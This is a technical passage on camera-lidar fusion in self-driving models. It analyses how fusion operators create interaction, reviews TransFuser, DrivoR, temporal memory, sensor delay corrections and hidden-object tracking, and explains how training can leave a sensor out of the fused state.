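### What each operator can express

Fusion layers mostly use four operations: adding, concatenating, gating and attending. A small calculation shows which of them allow interaction. Let c be 1 if the camera sees a shoulder beside the van and 0 if it does not, let l be 1 if the lidar has a return there and 0 if it has none, and let f(c, l) be the value that the layer computes. The interaction is

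I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The quantity I measures how much the camera's effect changes when the lidar return appears. It is zero for any sum g(c) + h(l) because the terms cancel.

| Operation | Example | I |
|---|---|---|
| Add | c + l | 0 |
| Concatenate, then a linear layer | 3c + 2l | 0 |
| Concatenate, then a linear layer and a cut-off at zero | max(0, c + l − 1) | 1 |
| Gate | c × 0.9 with a lidar return, c × 0.1 without | 0.8 |
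| Attend | c × 0.88 with a lidar return, c × 0.5 without | 0.38 |

Concatenation followed by a linear layer is similar to addition, because the layer multiplies each part of the concatenated vector by its own weights and adds the results. Concatenation has the advantage of keeping the parts separate until a later layer can do something more useful with them. The cut-off in the third example is the ReLU function, the standard non-linear step in many networks, and here it acts as a logical "and".

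A gate multiplies one stream by a number between 0 and 1. It creates interaction only if that number depends on the other sensor. A gate computed from the camera stream and applied to the same stream is still a function of the camera alone, g(c). With attention, the lidar patch affects both how much image information is combined with it and which parts of the image that information comes from. If the learned attention weights are the same for every scene, attention reduces to a fixed weighted average and the interaction disappears.

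A path that is linear from the sensors to the output cannot express any interaction, however many layers it has, because those layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. For example, two layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ are equivalent to one with the matrix W₂W₁. If A is the single matrix's columns for the camera's inputs c, and B is its columns for the lidar's inputs l, the output is Ac + Bl plus a constant, and I is zero. Convolution, averaging and resampling are all linear, so they cannot create an interaction by themselves. Non-linear encoders before the streams meet only change the output to g(c) + h(l), which also has no interaction. An interaction requires a non-linear or multiplicative step after the streams meet.

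Such a step does not guarantee interaction. The function max(0, c + l + 10) contains a cut-off, but the sum is always positive for our inputs, so the cut-off never acts and I is zero. A trained network may operate this way most of the time, so researchers have to measure synergy on real activations for any type of fusion.

Gunn and colleagues compared three of these operations in the last fusion step of their own model. Concatenation with a convolution scored 70.43 mAP, addition 70.32 and a gate 70.12. These differences are tiny and contradict an earlier finding in favour of gating. However, the attention step had already combined the streams before the model applied any of the three, so the results do not show that the choice of operation is unimportant in general.

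### TransFuser's two streams

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for driving in the CARLA simulator that uses attention repeatedly instead of once to combine camera and lidar data. One convolutional network processes a wide image stitched together from three cameras. Another processes a top-down grid that counts lidar points in cells 12.5 centimetres wide, with one layer for points at or below ground level and another for points above it. A transformer (a stack of attention layers) connects the two networks at four depths.

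At each connection, the model reduces the image features to a 5 × 22 grid of tokens and the lidar features to an 8 × 8 grid, then combines all 174 tokens into one set. Information can pass between any two tokens, whichever sensor they came from. The model then adds the results back into the two streams, which continue separately until the next connection. Each token carries a learned marker of its position, but the model has no calibration matrix for this exchange, so it has to learn from examples which parts of the image and the lidar grid belong together.

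After the last connection, the model averages each stream over all positions, converts the result into a vector of 512 numbers, and adds the two vectors. A small network reduces the sum to 64 numbers. A recurrent network then uses these numbers and the destination to produce four points for the car to drive through.

The final addition can carry any interaction that the transformers computed, because its inputs already depend on both sensors, even though it looks like the weakest operation in the table above. The averaging puts binding at greater risk. If the features only record "person", "van", "moving" and "still", a moving person beside a stationary van gives the same average as a stationary person beside a moving van. To distinguish these scenes, the network must form combined features such as "moving person" before it averages.

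Some modules read state other than the 512 numbers. During training, additional output modules read the two streams before the final sum, predicting depth and object classes from the image stream and a road map and vehicle positions from the lidar stream. When the car has stood still for 55 seconds, the controller makes it creep forward unless a separate check finds raw lidar points just ahead. That check bypasses the fused state, much like the emergency braking path discussed earlier.

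#### What the driving scores can tell us

Chitta and colleagues compared TransFuser with three variants. An image-only version keeps the whole architecture but replaces the lidar input with a fixed pattern of coordinates. Geometric fusion exchanges features only between places that correspond in three dimensions. Late fusion exchanges no features and adds the final vectors. The scores below combine the share of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The first and last columns show scores for groups of three trained networks working together. The middle column shows the average score of three networks tested one at a time, with the lidar check active throughout the drive.

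| Model | Longest6 routes, group of three | Longest6 routes, single networks with lidar check | CARLA leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 47.3 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Image-only version | 37.3 | 50.1 | 45.2 |
| Geometric fusion | 27.3 | 43.1 | 41.7 |
| Late fusion | 22.5 | 37.1 | 26.1 |

Late fusion and geometric fusion both did worse than the version without lidar, which surprised Chitta and colleagues. They attribute the poor results to a lack of global context. At a junction, the car has to relate a distant traffic light to nearby vehicles, but geometric fusion combines data only from matching locations.

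Late fusion's score, the lowest in the table, has at least two possible causes. Late fusion lacks the camera-lidar interaction that full attention, the top scorer, provides, and it also lacks a path that carries information from the image into the top-down stream. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for TransFuser* shows that this path matters even without lidar. The image-only version has no lidar input, and its transformers provide the path. When they were replaced with simple networks, the score fell from about 50 to 38.7.

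The benefit of the lidar input also varies. Lidar adds 16 points on the leaderboard but only 2.5 in the middle column, where different training runs of TransFuser averaged between 49.5 and 56.7. The lidar check may explain part of this, since it also gave the image-only network some lidar-based protection. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real-world driving, the supplement to *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch et al., 2026) lists 84.0 for TransFuser and 83.8 for its image-only version. An architecture that gives its sensor streams every opportunity to interact can still gain almost nothing from the second sensor on a given test.

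#### Where the attention goes

Chitta and colleagues also checked whether, for each token near a junction, at least one of the five tokens with the highest attention weights came from the other sensor. In the first two transformers, almost no lidar tokens met this condition. In the fourth, 90 to 100 per cent of lidar tokens and 78 to 90 per cent of image tokens did. The researchers conclude that the model combines the two sensors effectively.

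Chance alone would produce figures this high. The set contains 110 image tokens and 64 lidar tokens. If each token's top five places were filled at random, about 99 per cent of lidar tokens would have at least one image token among them, and about 90 per cent of image tokens would have at least one lidar token. The counts in the fourth transformer are therefore no evidence of a bias toward the other sensor. The near-zero counts in the early transformers are more informative because they are far below chance. At that stage, the lidar stream takes very little from the image.

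The attention maps in the supplement give another reason for caution. In the first transformer, image tokens always attend to nearly the same spot in the lidar grid, just in front of the car. In the third, lidar tokens always attend to a region near the bottom of the image. Such fixed attention connects the sensors but doesn't select information based on the scene. In the fourth transformer, attention shifts with the scene to areas near vehicles and traffic lights, which makes that layer the best candidate for real interaction between the sensors.

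### Collecting the scene in a few tokens

Other designs summarize the scene in a set of tokens. *Driving on Registers* presents DrivoR, a model with four cameras and no lidar, so it tests how a network merges several views rather than several modalities. For each camera, a vision transformer processes the image patches together with 16 extra tokens called registers, which start from random values and are trained to collect what the planner needs. The model then discards the patches, so the planner's only information about the scene comes from the 64 registers.

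Using far fewer tokens barely lowers the driving score. Kirby and colleagues report a score of 90.0 on their NAVSIM validation set with 64 tokens and 90.2 with all of the roughly 16,000. The score multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by an average of ratings for safety margin, progress and comfort. Using 20 tokens gave 89.7, as did averaging neighbouring patches down to 64 tokens without registers.

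The front camera's registers specialise in different things, such as the vehicle ahead, traffic lights and the edge of the road. All but one of the rear camera's registers are nearly identical. Kirby and colleagues suggest that this reduces noise for the planner, since less of what matters for driving happens behind the car.

In DrivoR, each camera has its own registers, and the encoder processes one camera at a time, so the 64 tokens are four separate summaries, one per camera. The decoders, which read the registers, are the first modules to combine the views. One decoder proposes paths for the car and relies mainly on the front camera. Another rates the proposals and relies more on the side and rear cameras when the path or the risk of a collision makes them relevant. Both decoders read the same registers, but each combines the views separately.

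Separating the two tasks improves the driving score. It was 84.7 with one decoder for both tasks, 86.8 with separate decoders, and 90.0 when the separate rating decoder received only the finished paths, without the internal features that had produced them. The two tasks need different views of the scene, and here they do worse when they share one combined state.

The model in *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) merges the views earlier. Its scene tokens attend jointly to all cameras and several moments in time, so a single token can combine a cyclist in the left camera with the same cyclist in the front camera half a second later. At certain layers, *ConDenseDrive* (2026) calculates the average attention each image token receives from registers trained for planning. It keeps a fixed share of the tokens with the highest averages and merges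 the rest into one. If the token for the pedestrian's shoulder is not kept, its features are merged with those of the pavement and the sky, and later layers are unlikely to separate them again.

### Compression and integration

A narrow summary seems to require integration, because the network no longer has room to store each sensor's information separately. Whether this is true depends on how narrow the summary is and whether the network combines the sensor streams before or after producing it.

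Suppose the camera and the lidar each provide four bits of useful information, and three of those bits are the same for both. An eight-bit summary can store both sets separately. A five-bit summary can hold everything only if it stores the three common bits once, which forces the network to represent some content shared by both sensors. A four-bit summary must leave something out. Training then keeps whatever helps most with the task, which may well be the camera's four bits and nothing from the lidar. Too much compression can therefore produce a model that relies on one sensor.

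Compression forces interaction between sensor streams only in special cases. Suppose a camera and a lidar each produce one bit indicating whether the space beside the van is occupied, and the planner needs only to know whether the two bits match. A two-bit summary can carry both readings and leave the comparison to the planner. If the summary is limited to one bit, the network must compare the readings before writing it, and the result cannot be expressed as a sum of separate contributions from each sensor. This works only if the part of the network that writes the summary has access to both sensors. DrivoR's encoder processes one camera at a time, so even limiting it to a single register per camera would only shorten each camera's summary, not force the encoder to compare views.

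Real summaries are also larger than their token counts suggest. Each token is a vector of hundreds of numbers, so DrivoR's 64 tokens contain many thousands. Its score barely changes between 20 and 128 tokens, which suggests that capacity does not limit it. TransFuser is a better candidate for forced integration because its summary has only 512 numbers and it combines its sensor streams beforehand. But the network could still use 256 of those numbers for the image and 256 for the lidar, and we would have to examine the trained state to find out how it has divided them.

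### From research models to cars on the road

Several of these designs come from companies that supply the car industry or work closely with it. Kirby and most of the colleagues who developed DrivoR work at valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the supplier Valeo. Gunn and co-authors thank colleagues at FiveAI and Bosch, and one of Dworak's co-authors works at Aptiv. Their papers show which kinds of fusion the industry is studying, but we cannot infer what a production car runs because they report on research models and public datasets.

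Liu and colleagues reported that Waymo's vehicles in 2022 had 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, but a list of sensors doesn't show how the car combines their data. The same 40 sensors could feed a single grid, a few hundred tokens or three separate detectors. An outsider applying the criteria to a deployed car from its documentation would need to know at which layer the streams first meet, what non-linear steps follow, and which modules, including any emergency braking, use the result.

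## How a fused state is carried through time

A fusion layer can combine its sensors' data perfectly and still have no memory. If the network builds a new grid for every frame and discards the old one, the pedestrian beside the van disappears from the grid as soon as a bus hides her. The grid is then the same as it would be if the street were empty.

Storing recent data only postpones the problem of carrying a fused state through time. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo et al., 2025) describes a detector from the robotaxi company Zoox that keeps one second of radar returns because they are sparse. Such a buffer holds old measurements, but not conclusions drawn from them, such as "person, walking left".

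Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a state as a summary of what is needed to predict the future, inferred from all past observations and actions. A system can maintain one without storing the whole past by repeating two steps:

state(t) = update(predict(state(t−1), action), observations(t))

The Kalman filter does this for a single track. Learned systems replace one or both steps with neural networks.

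### Three kinds of learned memory

BEVFormer, the camera-only detector mentioned earlier, keeps the previous bird's-eye-view grid. In the prediction step, it shifts the grid to account for the car's motion. At 50 km/h the car travels 6.9 metres in half a second, so the parked van's features have to move 17 cells on a grid with 0.4-metre cells. In the update step, each cell attends to the shifted grid near its own position and then to the new images. The shift corrects only for the car's motion, so a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s is about two cells from her old features, and the attention layer has to learn to find them.

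Other detectors carry objects forward instead of a map. An object query is a feature vector that stands for one possible object and collects evidence about it from the sensor features. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector with 900 queries that can carry over up to 600 from earlier frames. The confidence of the carried-over queries decays over time. Each query has its own box, which the model can move according to the object's estimated velocity. This helps with binding, because the features from successive frames accumulate in one object's query. But if the query's confidence falls too far, the detector loses the object's whole history.

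A latent world model predicts the next state of the whole scene. The state is "latent" because it is a learned code rather than a list of measured quantities. *HERMES++* (2026) describes the usual form as an encoder that turns observations into a latent state, a transition model that advances this state given an action, and a decoder that turns the result back into observations. This form covers only prediction. The Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents also corrects the predicted state with each new observation. Without corrections, errors accumulate, and *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists drift over long predictions among the field's main problems.

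| Memory | Contents of the state | Predict | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted grid | Features for each map cell | Shift the grid by the car's own motion | Attend to the old grid and the new sensor features |
| Object queries | A vector and a box for each possible object | Move each box by its estimated velocity | Attend to new features, add queries, drop weak ones |
| Latent world model | A learned code for the whole scene | Advance the code, given the car's action | Correct the code with new data, if the model has this step |

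Some driving models use a world model only in training. In *ReDrive*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a camera encoder to help predict the features of the next four frames from the last four, then removed the predictor. The finished model scored 91.0 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser. Learning to predict evidently improved its features, but the model carries no predicted state from one moment to the next.

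### Sensors that report at different times

The update step assumes that all observations describe the same moment, but real sensors rarely take measurements at the same time. In nuScenes, the cameras run at 12 frames per second and the lidar at 20 sweeps per second. The points within a single lidar sweep are also measured at different moments. In the dataset *CATS-V2V* (2025), the vehicles' cameras take three frames during each sweep. *CATS-V2V* therefore matches each lidar point to the camera frame closest in time, then corrects the point's position for movement in the remaining interval.

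If a car crosses ahead of us at 15 m/s and the lidar data arrive 100 milliseconds late, the car has moved 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 metres, or almost four grid cells. Its lidar features are therefore at its old position, while its camera features are at its current one. Our own motion also shifts the lidar features, but we can measure that motion and correct the whole grid at once. Correcting the remaining 1.5 metres requires an estimate of the other car's velocity. An estimate of 13 m/s would correct 1.3 metres and leave an error of 20 centimetres, or half a cell.

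In *AsyncBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on nuScenes by giving half-second-old lidar data to a camera-lidar detector. Their added module, also called AsyncBEV, estimates a velocity for each grid cell from the camera and lidar features together, multiplies it by the delay and moves the late features by the resulting distance. The scores below are nuScenes detection scores (NDS), which combine mAP with the accuracy of the detected boxes on a scale from 0 to 100.

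| Lidar delay and correction | Static objects | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 69.0 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 s, no correction | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 s, own motion only | 67.5 | 26.8 |
| 0.5 s, detector retrained on delayed data | 65.4 | 41.5 |
| 0.5 s, AsyncBEV with the detector frozen | 67.0 | 39.6 |
| 0.5 s, AsyncBEV with the detector retrained | 67.6 | 43.4 |

Correcting for the car's own motion restores detection of static objects but barely helps with moving ones. The frozen detector gives the clearest evidence about binding, because the detector itself did not change and its 12.8-point gain on moving objects must therefore come from AsyncBEV moving the delayed features. Retraining on delayed data helps about as much, but the detector may rely less on the affected sensor, as with miscalibration.

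Fan and colleagues' results show why that possibility matters. When their camera data were 100 milliseconds late, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 52.8 to 36.6 per cent for cars and from 28.2 to 6.3 per cent for pedestrians. The detector already received the time offset of every lidar and radar point, but this did not help without suitable training. Adding a small share of delayed examples to the training data brought the pedestrian score back to 26.8. However, the original detector scored 30.1 on pedestrians with its camera features switched off, compared with 28.2 with a punctual camera. The retrained detector could therefore have recovered on pedestrians by ignoring the camera. The cyclist scores are weak evidence that it did not ignore the camera completely, since they were 32.1 with the late camera and 30.9 without one.

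A system can also advance its state to the time of each measurement, from any sensor, and update it with that measurement. StreamingFlow does this with a recurrent network that models continuous time, so it follows the general formula more closely than AsyncBEV. When Wang and colleagues added each method to a second detector, StreamingFlow was slower, processing one frame per second compared with 2.7 for AsyncBEV. With half a second of lidar delay, StreamingFlow scored 34.4 on moving objects and AsyncBEV scored 37.8.

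### One latent for camera and lidar

In *UniWorld*, Min (2023) trained a model to predict from camera images which small cubes of space contain lidar points, both now and in later frames. Lidar was used only as the training target, so the encoder computes its latent from camera images alone, though training on lidar taught it geometry. A latent that combined camera and lidar input would be a strong candidate for an integrated state. After this training, Min discarded the decoder and used the encoder to initialise other models.

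UniWorld shows that a model can predict part of what a lidar measures from camera images, and that learning to do so improves detection and motion prediction. This training raised BEVFormer's detection score from 37.1 to 39.7 mAP. In a motion prediction test with another model, the overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 38.7 to 39.4 per cent after training on present occupancy, and to 40.5 per cent when the training included future occupancy.

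*BEVWorld* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, encodes both camera and lidar data. The lidar features of each grid cell attend to image features sampled at four heights above it, and the network compresses the result to four numbers per cell. A decoder expands the grid into a 3D volume and traces rays through it. It combines the features along a camera ray into part of an image, and computes the expected distance to a surface along a laser ray. The model learns by reconstructing its input images and lidar points, without human labels.

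Zhang and colleagues compared several combinations of inputs and outputs. The image error below (Fréchet inception distance) measures the difference between the statistics of reconstructed and real images. The lidar error (Chamfer distance) measures how far points in one cloud are from the nearest points in the other. Lower values are better for both.

| Input | Output | Image error | Lidar error |
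|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Images | 19.18 | – |
| Cameras | Lidar points | – | 2.67 |
| Lidar | Lidar points | – | 0.19 |
| Both | Both | 5.54 | 0.15 |

So lidar points can be predicted from the cameras, but with 14 times the error of reconstructing them from lidar. The comparison doesn't include predicting camera images from lidar. The rows also appear to come from separately trained versions of the model, in which case they don't show what the joint model's latent would contain if one sensor failed.

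The last row is the best evidence of shared content. Adding lidar reduced the image error by 71 per cent, so the model probably uses lidar information to draw images. A pixel-by-pixel measure became slightly worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its poor handling of blur. The decoder's design also encourages sharing, because drawing a pixel requires knowing where the ray meets a surface, which lidar measures. Good reconstruction of both sensors' data would not by itself show sharing, since the network could use some of each cell's four numbers for the camera and the rest for lidar, as TransFuser could with its 512.

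A second network predicts future grids from three past ones and the car's movements. The lidar error grows to 0.44 at one second ahead and 0.73 at three. But the encoder processes each frame separately, so a new observation adds another grid to the history without correcting the earlier prediction. BEVWorld can therefore predict with a shared latent of sorts, but it does not maintain a state in the sense of the formula.

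Newer models combine their inputs in different ways. *OmniGen* (2025) also generates camera and lidar data from a shared bird's-eye-view space. *UniDriveDreamer* (2026) keeps separate encoders and decoders, rescales the lidar codes to match the distribution of the camera codes, and processes both sets in one transformer. Any interaction between the two sets has to arise in the transformer, because matching their distributions does not give them common content. *LO-World* (2026) has a single latent and a shared decoder, but it encodes lidar together with a labelled 3D map of occupied space, not with camera images.

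*Sensor2Sensor* (2026) reports that its generated lidar points line up with the objects in its generated images, and concludes that the model has learned a coherent 3D representation of the scene. The alignment shows that the two outputs are coordinated, but two separate codes that exchange information during generation could also produce it. Realistic images are even weaker evidence, because a powerful image generator can invent plausible detail that the latent didn't contain. *HERMES++* predicts only lidar points, to keep a pre-trained image generator from obscuring what the shared representation contributes.

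### Objects that no sensor detects

At any moment, about 30 per cent of the road users and other objects in nuScenes return no lidar or radar points, according to Papais and colleagues. Standard training removes the labels for these objects, which teaches a model that an object stops existing when the sensors lose it. Papais and colleagues kept these labels and reconstructed others from the objects' paths before and after they disappeared, adding about 400,000 boxes in total.

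The BeyondSight model follows the general formula closely. One decoder advances the old queries without access to the images, and a second compares them with the new images. A third keeps whichever version of each object has the higher confidence and refines it. The model uses only cameras, so it tests persistence but not fusion.

The model needed both the memory and the new labels to detect hidden objects well. With standard labels, adding the new decoders left the score for hidden objects at 0 mAP. With the new labels but the old architecture, the score was 2.1. The complete model reached 24.9, compared with 42.1 for observable objects. Some of the "hidden" objects may be visible to the cameras, because they are defined using only lidar and radar, but this probably explains little of the gain, since the old architecture scored only 2.1 with the same labels.

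The original model, SparseDrive, probably forgot less than its mAP of zero suggests. Its NDS for hidden objects was 25.5, and a model can earn points for box accuracy only on objects it has matched. The nuScenes rules also count precision below 10 per cent as zero when computing mAP, so a model that produces a few correct boxes among many false ones can score zero.

| Time since last observed | Objects retained | mAP | NDS | Box accuracy |
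|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 30.7 | 40.1 | 49.5 |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 23.0 | 33.0 | 43.0 |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 21.9 | 22.6 | 23.3 |

Papais and colleagues do not report separate position, velocity and class errors for hidden objects, but their scores allow a rough comparison. In mAP, a match requires the right class and approximately the right position. NDS is the average of mAP and a box accuracy score that covers position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as "standing", so box accuracy equals 2 × NDS − mAP. Between the last two rows, mAP hardly changes while box accuracy falls by almost half. This suggests that the class and rough position of the remaining objects last longer than the finer details, although we cannot tell whether velocity is among the first lost.

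Retention also produces many false predictions. In the first two seconds, 85 per cent of the model's predictions of hidden objects matched no real hidden object, and after four seconds the share was 98 per cent. Many of these predictions may have low confidence, but a planner that acted on all of them would brake for many objects that aren't there.

The benchmark also allows a generous margin of error in position. For a pedestrian last seen walking steadily at 1.5 m/s, the extra tolerance is 1.9 metres after four seconds out of sight. The benchmark also assumes roughly continuous movement, so it cannot test whether a model handles a pedestrian who suddenly stops behind the van.

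BeyondSight does well on common use because motion prediction and planning use the same set of objects. With the planner's design unchanged, the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres. In 600 samples where a hidden road user came near the planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08 per cent. This is a drop from roughly one collision to half a collision, averaged over several time horizons, so the difference is too small to support a claim about safety.

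None of these experiments tests what happens when low sun blinds the camera while lidar and radar still track the pedestrian. BeyondSight has no other sensor to track her with, and the timing studies delay a sensor's data but don't check what the model retains from before the delay. A direct test would let a multi-sensor model identify her, cut off the camera, and check a few seconds later whether the model still classifies the lidar detection as a person.

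## How training can leave a sensor out of the fused state

The fusion layers described so far connect every sensor to the fused state, but training determines how much useful information from each sensor reaches it. Modality collapse can therefore occur even in a network whose architecture connects all the sensors in the same way.

### One error for all the sensors

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The encoders usually learn from the same loss. Once the network can get most answers right from one sensor, the other encoders have little error left to learn from.

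A model with two weights shows the effect. It should output 1 when a pedestrian is present and 0 when the road is empty. When a pedestrian is present, the lidar feature is 1 but the camera feature is only 0.1, because the camera's encoder has not yet learned to judge distance. The output is a × lidar + b × camera, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The weight a therefore grows ten times as fast as b, and the lidar's contribution to the output grows a hundred times as fast as the camera's. Training stops when the two contributions add to 1, with about 0.99 from the lidar and 0.01 from the camera.

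The camera feature indicated the pedestrian perfectly and only needed to be multiplied by ten. But if the lidar fails, the trained model outputs 0.01 instead of 1. In a real network, training would also improve the camera's encoder, but the encoder learns from the same shrinking error.

### When a second input makes things worse

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, documented an early case outside driving. They trained networks on the Kinetics video dataset to recognise 400 human actions from image frames, audio and optical flow (a map of how each part of the image moves). A network using only frames classified 72.6 per cent of the videos correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent with audio added, 71.3 per cent with optical flow added, and 70.0 per cent with both.

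A joint network could always match the frames-only network by setting the weights for its other inputs to zero, but gradient descent did not find that solution. The joint networks generally overfitted, meaning they fitted the training videos better but did worse on new ones. Audio overfitted most and frames least, so no single training schedule suited both. Stopping early, for example, tended to leave the frames undertrained.

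The audio must have made the joint network worse, because a network that ignored it would have scored 72.6. This differs slightly from modality collapse, in which the network ignores a sensor.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each input its own classifier and loss in addition to the joint ones. It weights each loss by G/O², where G is the recent improvement on held-out data and O is the recent growth in overfitting. For example, if G is 2 and O is 1 for the frames, their weight is 2. If G is 1 and O is 2 for the audio, its weight is 0.25. The method raised the accuracy with frames and audio to 74.7 per cent, or 75.8 when the researchers updated the weights during training, which showed that the audio was useful. However, the separate losses reward each encoder for predicting the answer from its own input, so they discourage the network from neglecting an input but don't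 encourage interaction between inputs.

### The car's own motion as a shortcut

Many driving models receive ego status, which consists of measurements such as the car's own speed, acceleration and heading. This input is even easier to learn from than lidar. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight ahead. In those scenes, a planner can usually do well by continuing the car's current motion.

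The test used Ego-MLP, a small network that receives ego status and a driving command, such as "turn left", but no sensor data. The table compares it with UniAD and VAD, which plan a path from camera images and, in these versions, also give the planner ego status. All figures are averages over paths of up to three seconds, compared with recordings of a human driver.

| Planner | Distance from the human's path (m) | Collisions with road users (%) | Kerb collisions (%) |
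|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |

Ego-MLP, a planner without any view of the road, matches the full models on the first two measures, which were the usual ones at the time. It does worse than both full models on the kerb measure, which Li and colleagues added.

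Blank images reduced VAD's object detection score to zero but moved its planned path only nine centimetres further from the human's. Li and colleagues conclude that planning remains largely unaffected. However, collisions with road users rose by about 60 per cent and kerb collisions by half, which suggests more caution. VAD was using its cameras for something that barely affects the distance measure.

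When the researchers instead halved the speed reported to VAD, the path error rose to 3.19 metres, and when they reported a speed of zero, it rose to 6.16 metres. The second error is almost twice the first, as we would expect from a planner that mostly multiplies speed by time. The small effect of the blank images is better evidence of a shortcut than this sensitivity to speed, because any sensible plan has to start from the car's actual motion.

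Li and colleagues also built a simple camera-based planner and trained it with and without ego status. The version with ego status converged very quickly. Its bird's-eye-view features were most active close to the car and often behind it, while those of the version without ego status were most active in the area ahead. The researchers suspect the version with ego status learned almost nothing from the images, much as the camera weight in our small model stopped growing once the lidar had removed the error.

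Choosing models by their average scores can even favour such neglect. When Li and colleagues also trained the version without ego status to map the road, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent on turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads. Only 13 per cent of the evaluation scenes are turns, so the overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent, and anyone choosing by that rate would reject the model that makes better use of the road layout.

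In simulated driving, models that imitate recorded driving can learn a similar shortcut, which Chitta and colleagues describe as an "inertia problem". A stationary car in the training data usually stays stationary, so a model may learn never to set off again after stopping. TransFuser's controller therefore makes the car creep forward after a long stop.

### When noise and signal share neurons

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a sensor that starts slowly may not catch up later in training. The theory concerns polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. In a fusion layer, such a neuron may combine a useful feature from one modality with noise from another.

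Suppose a neuron's value is r + g, where r is a pedestrian's lidar return and g is flicker from glare in the camera image. Reducing the neuron's influence on later layers suppresses both the glare and the lidar return. If a second neuron responded only to the glare, the network could recover the lidar return by computing (r + g) − g = r. Without that second neuron, the network can still improve by weakening the camera's connections to the first one, but this suppresses any useful camera features that use the same connections along with the glare.

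The theory explains the missing second neuron by the rank of the weight updates, which is the number of independent directions in which they change a layer. Earlier work found that gradient descent tends to favour low-rank solutions, and Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that it therefore packs features into shared neurons even when the network has room to separate them. They also argue that noise is more likely than useful features to end up in another modality's neurons, because it is closer to random and overlaps slightly with many directions. The modality with more noise then does little to reduce the loss, and training drops it.

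#### Checking the bounds

Chaudhuri and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability p that a polysemantic neuron combines features from different modalities. For m modalities whose encoders produce d₁ to d_m features, with d_min the smallest of these numbers, the bound is

p ≥ m(m − 1) d_min² / (d₁ + … + d_m)²

They describe this as quadratic growth in the number of modalities. The numerator does contain m(m − 1), but each new encoder also increases the total in the denominator. If every encoder has the same width d, the bound becomes

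m(m − 1)d² / (md)² = (m − 1)/m

The bound rises from 1/2 for two modalities to 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four, and reaches only 9/10 for ten. Adding a radar to a camera and a lidar raises the bound by less than adding the lidar to the camera did.

The proof counts pairs of features. Two encoders with 100 features each give 19,900 pairs, of which 10,000 cross modalities. A randomly chosen pair therefore has about a 50% chance of coming from different encoders, but training doesn't necessarily combine features at random. Pairs that cross modalities also aren't always harmful. For example, a neuron that combines the camera and lidar features of the same pedestrian crosses modalities, and shared content requires this kind of combination.

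The argument about rank also has a gap, because its theorem gives little reason to expect shared neurons at the end of a long training run. Let γ be the number of features stored in a group of weights divided by the number of dimensions available to them, so that γ is greater than 1 when features share dimensions. Under the theorem, the distance between these weights and a low-rank target is at most γ^(−1/n) after n training steps. Earlier research suggests that training moves the weights toward this target. For γ = 4, the bound is 0.25 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. As training continues, it approaches 1, the bound for weights with one feature per dimension.

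It also assumes that all features are equally informative about the answer, which is unlikely to be true of camera and lidar features. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the unequal case open. The mechanism remains plausible, but the evidence for it has to come mainly from experiments.

#### Experiments on patient records and digits

Most of these experiments used MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records such as clinical notes, laboratory values and medications. The models predicted whether a patient would die within 90 days of discharge or return to hospital within 15 days. Chaudhuri and colleagues also used avMNIST, which pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. None of the data came from driving sensors, and neither dataset requires a network to match objects in space.

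One experiment compared two copies of the encoder for the modality that the fused model tends to drop. The first copy learned only through the fusion layers, while the second also had its own loss. With two modalities, the lowest training loss was 27.7 for the first copy and 8.0 for the second. With five modalities, the losses were 167.3 and 9.6. Training only through the fusion layers left the encoder undertrained, especially with five modalities. But the first copy's loss increased sixfold while the collision bound for equal widths rises only from 0.5 to 0.8, so random pairing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A dominant input that removes the shared error early would also leave the encoder undertrained.

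Another experiment tested the role of rank more specifically by forcing a model of digit images to give more weight to the modality it would otherwise drop. At the strongest setting, the rank of its joint representation fell from 477 to 96, well below the 198 of a model trained on a single modality. The model was evidently using the extra input in only a few dimensions. Two remedies limited the fall, to ranks of 270 and 395.

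### Making the encoders resemble one another

The milder of these remedies is cross-modal distillation, which trains the neglected modality's encoder to imitate the features that a stronger modality's encoder produces for the same example. On the hospital data, this raised the score for predicting deaths from 0.920 to 0.935. The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so guessing would give 0.5. When there are several modalities, the order of training matters. Training with the weakest teacher first and the strongest last gave the 0.935, while the reverse order gave 0.865, below the 0.920 without distillation.

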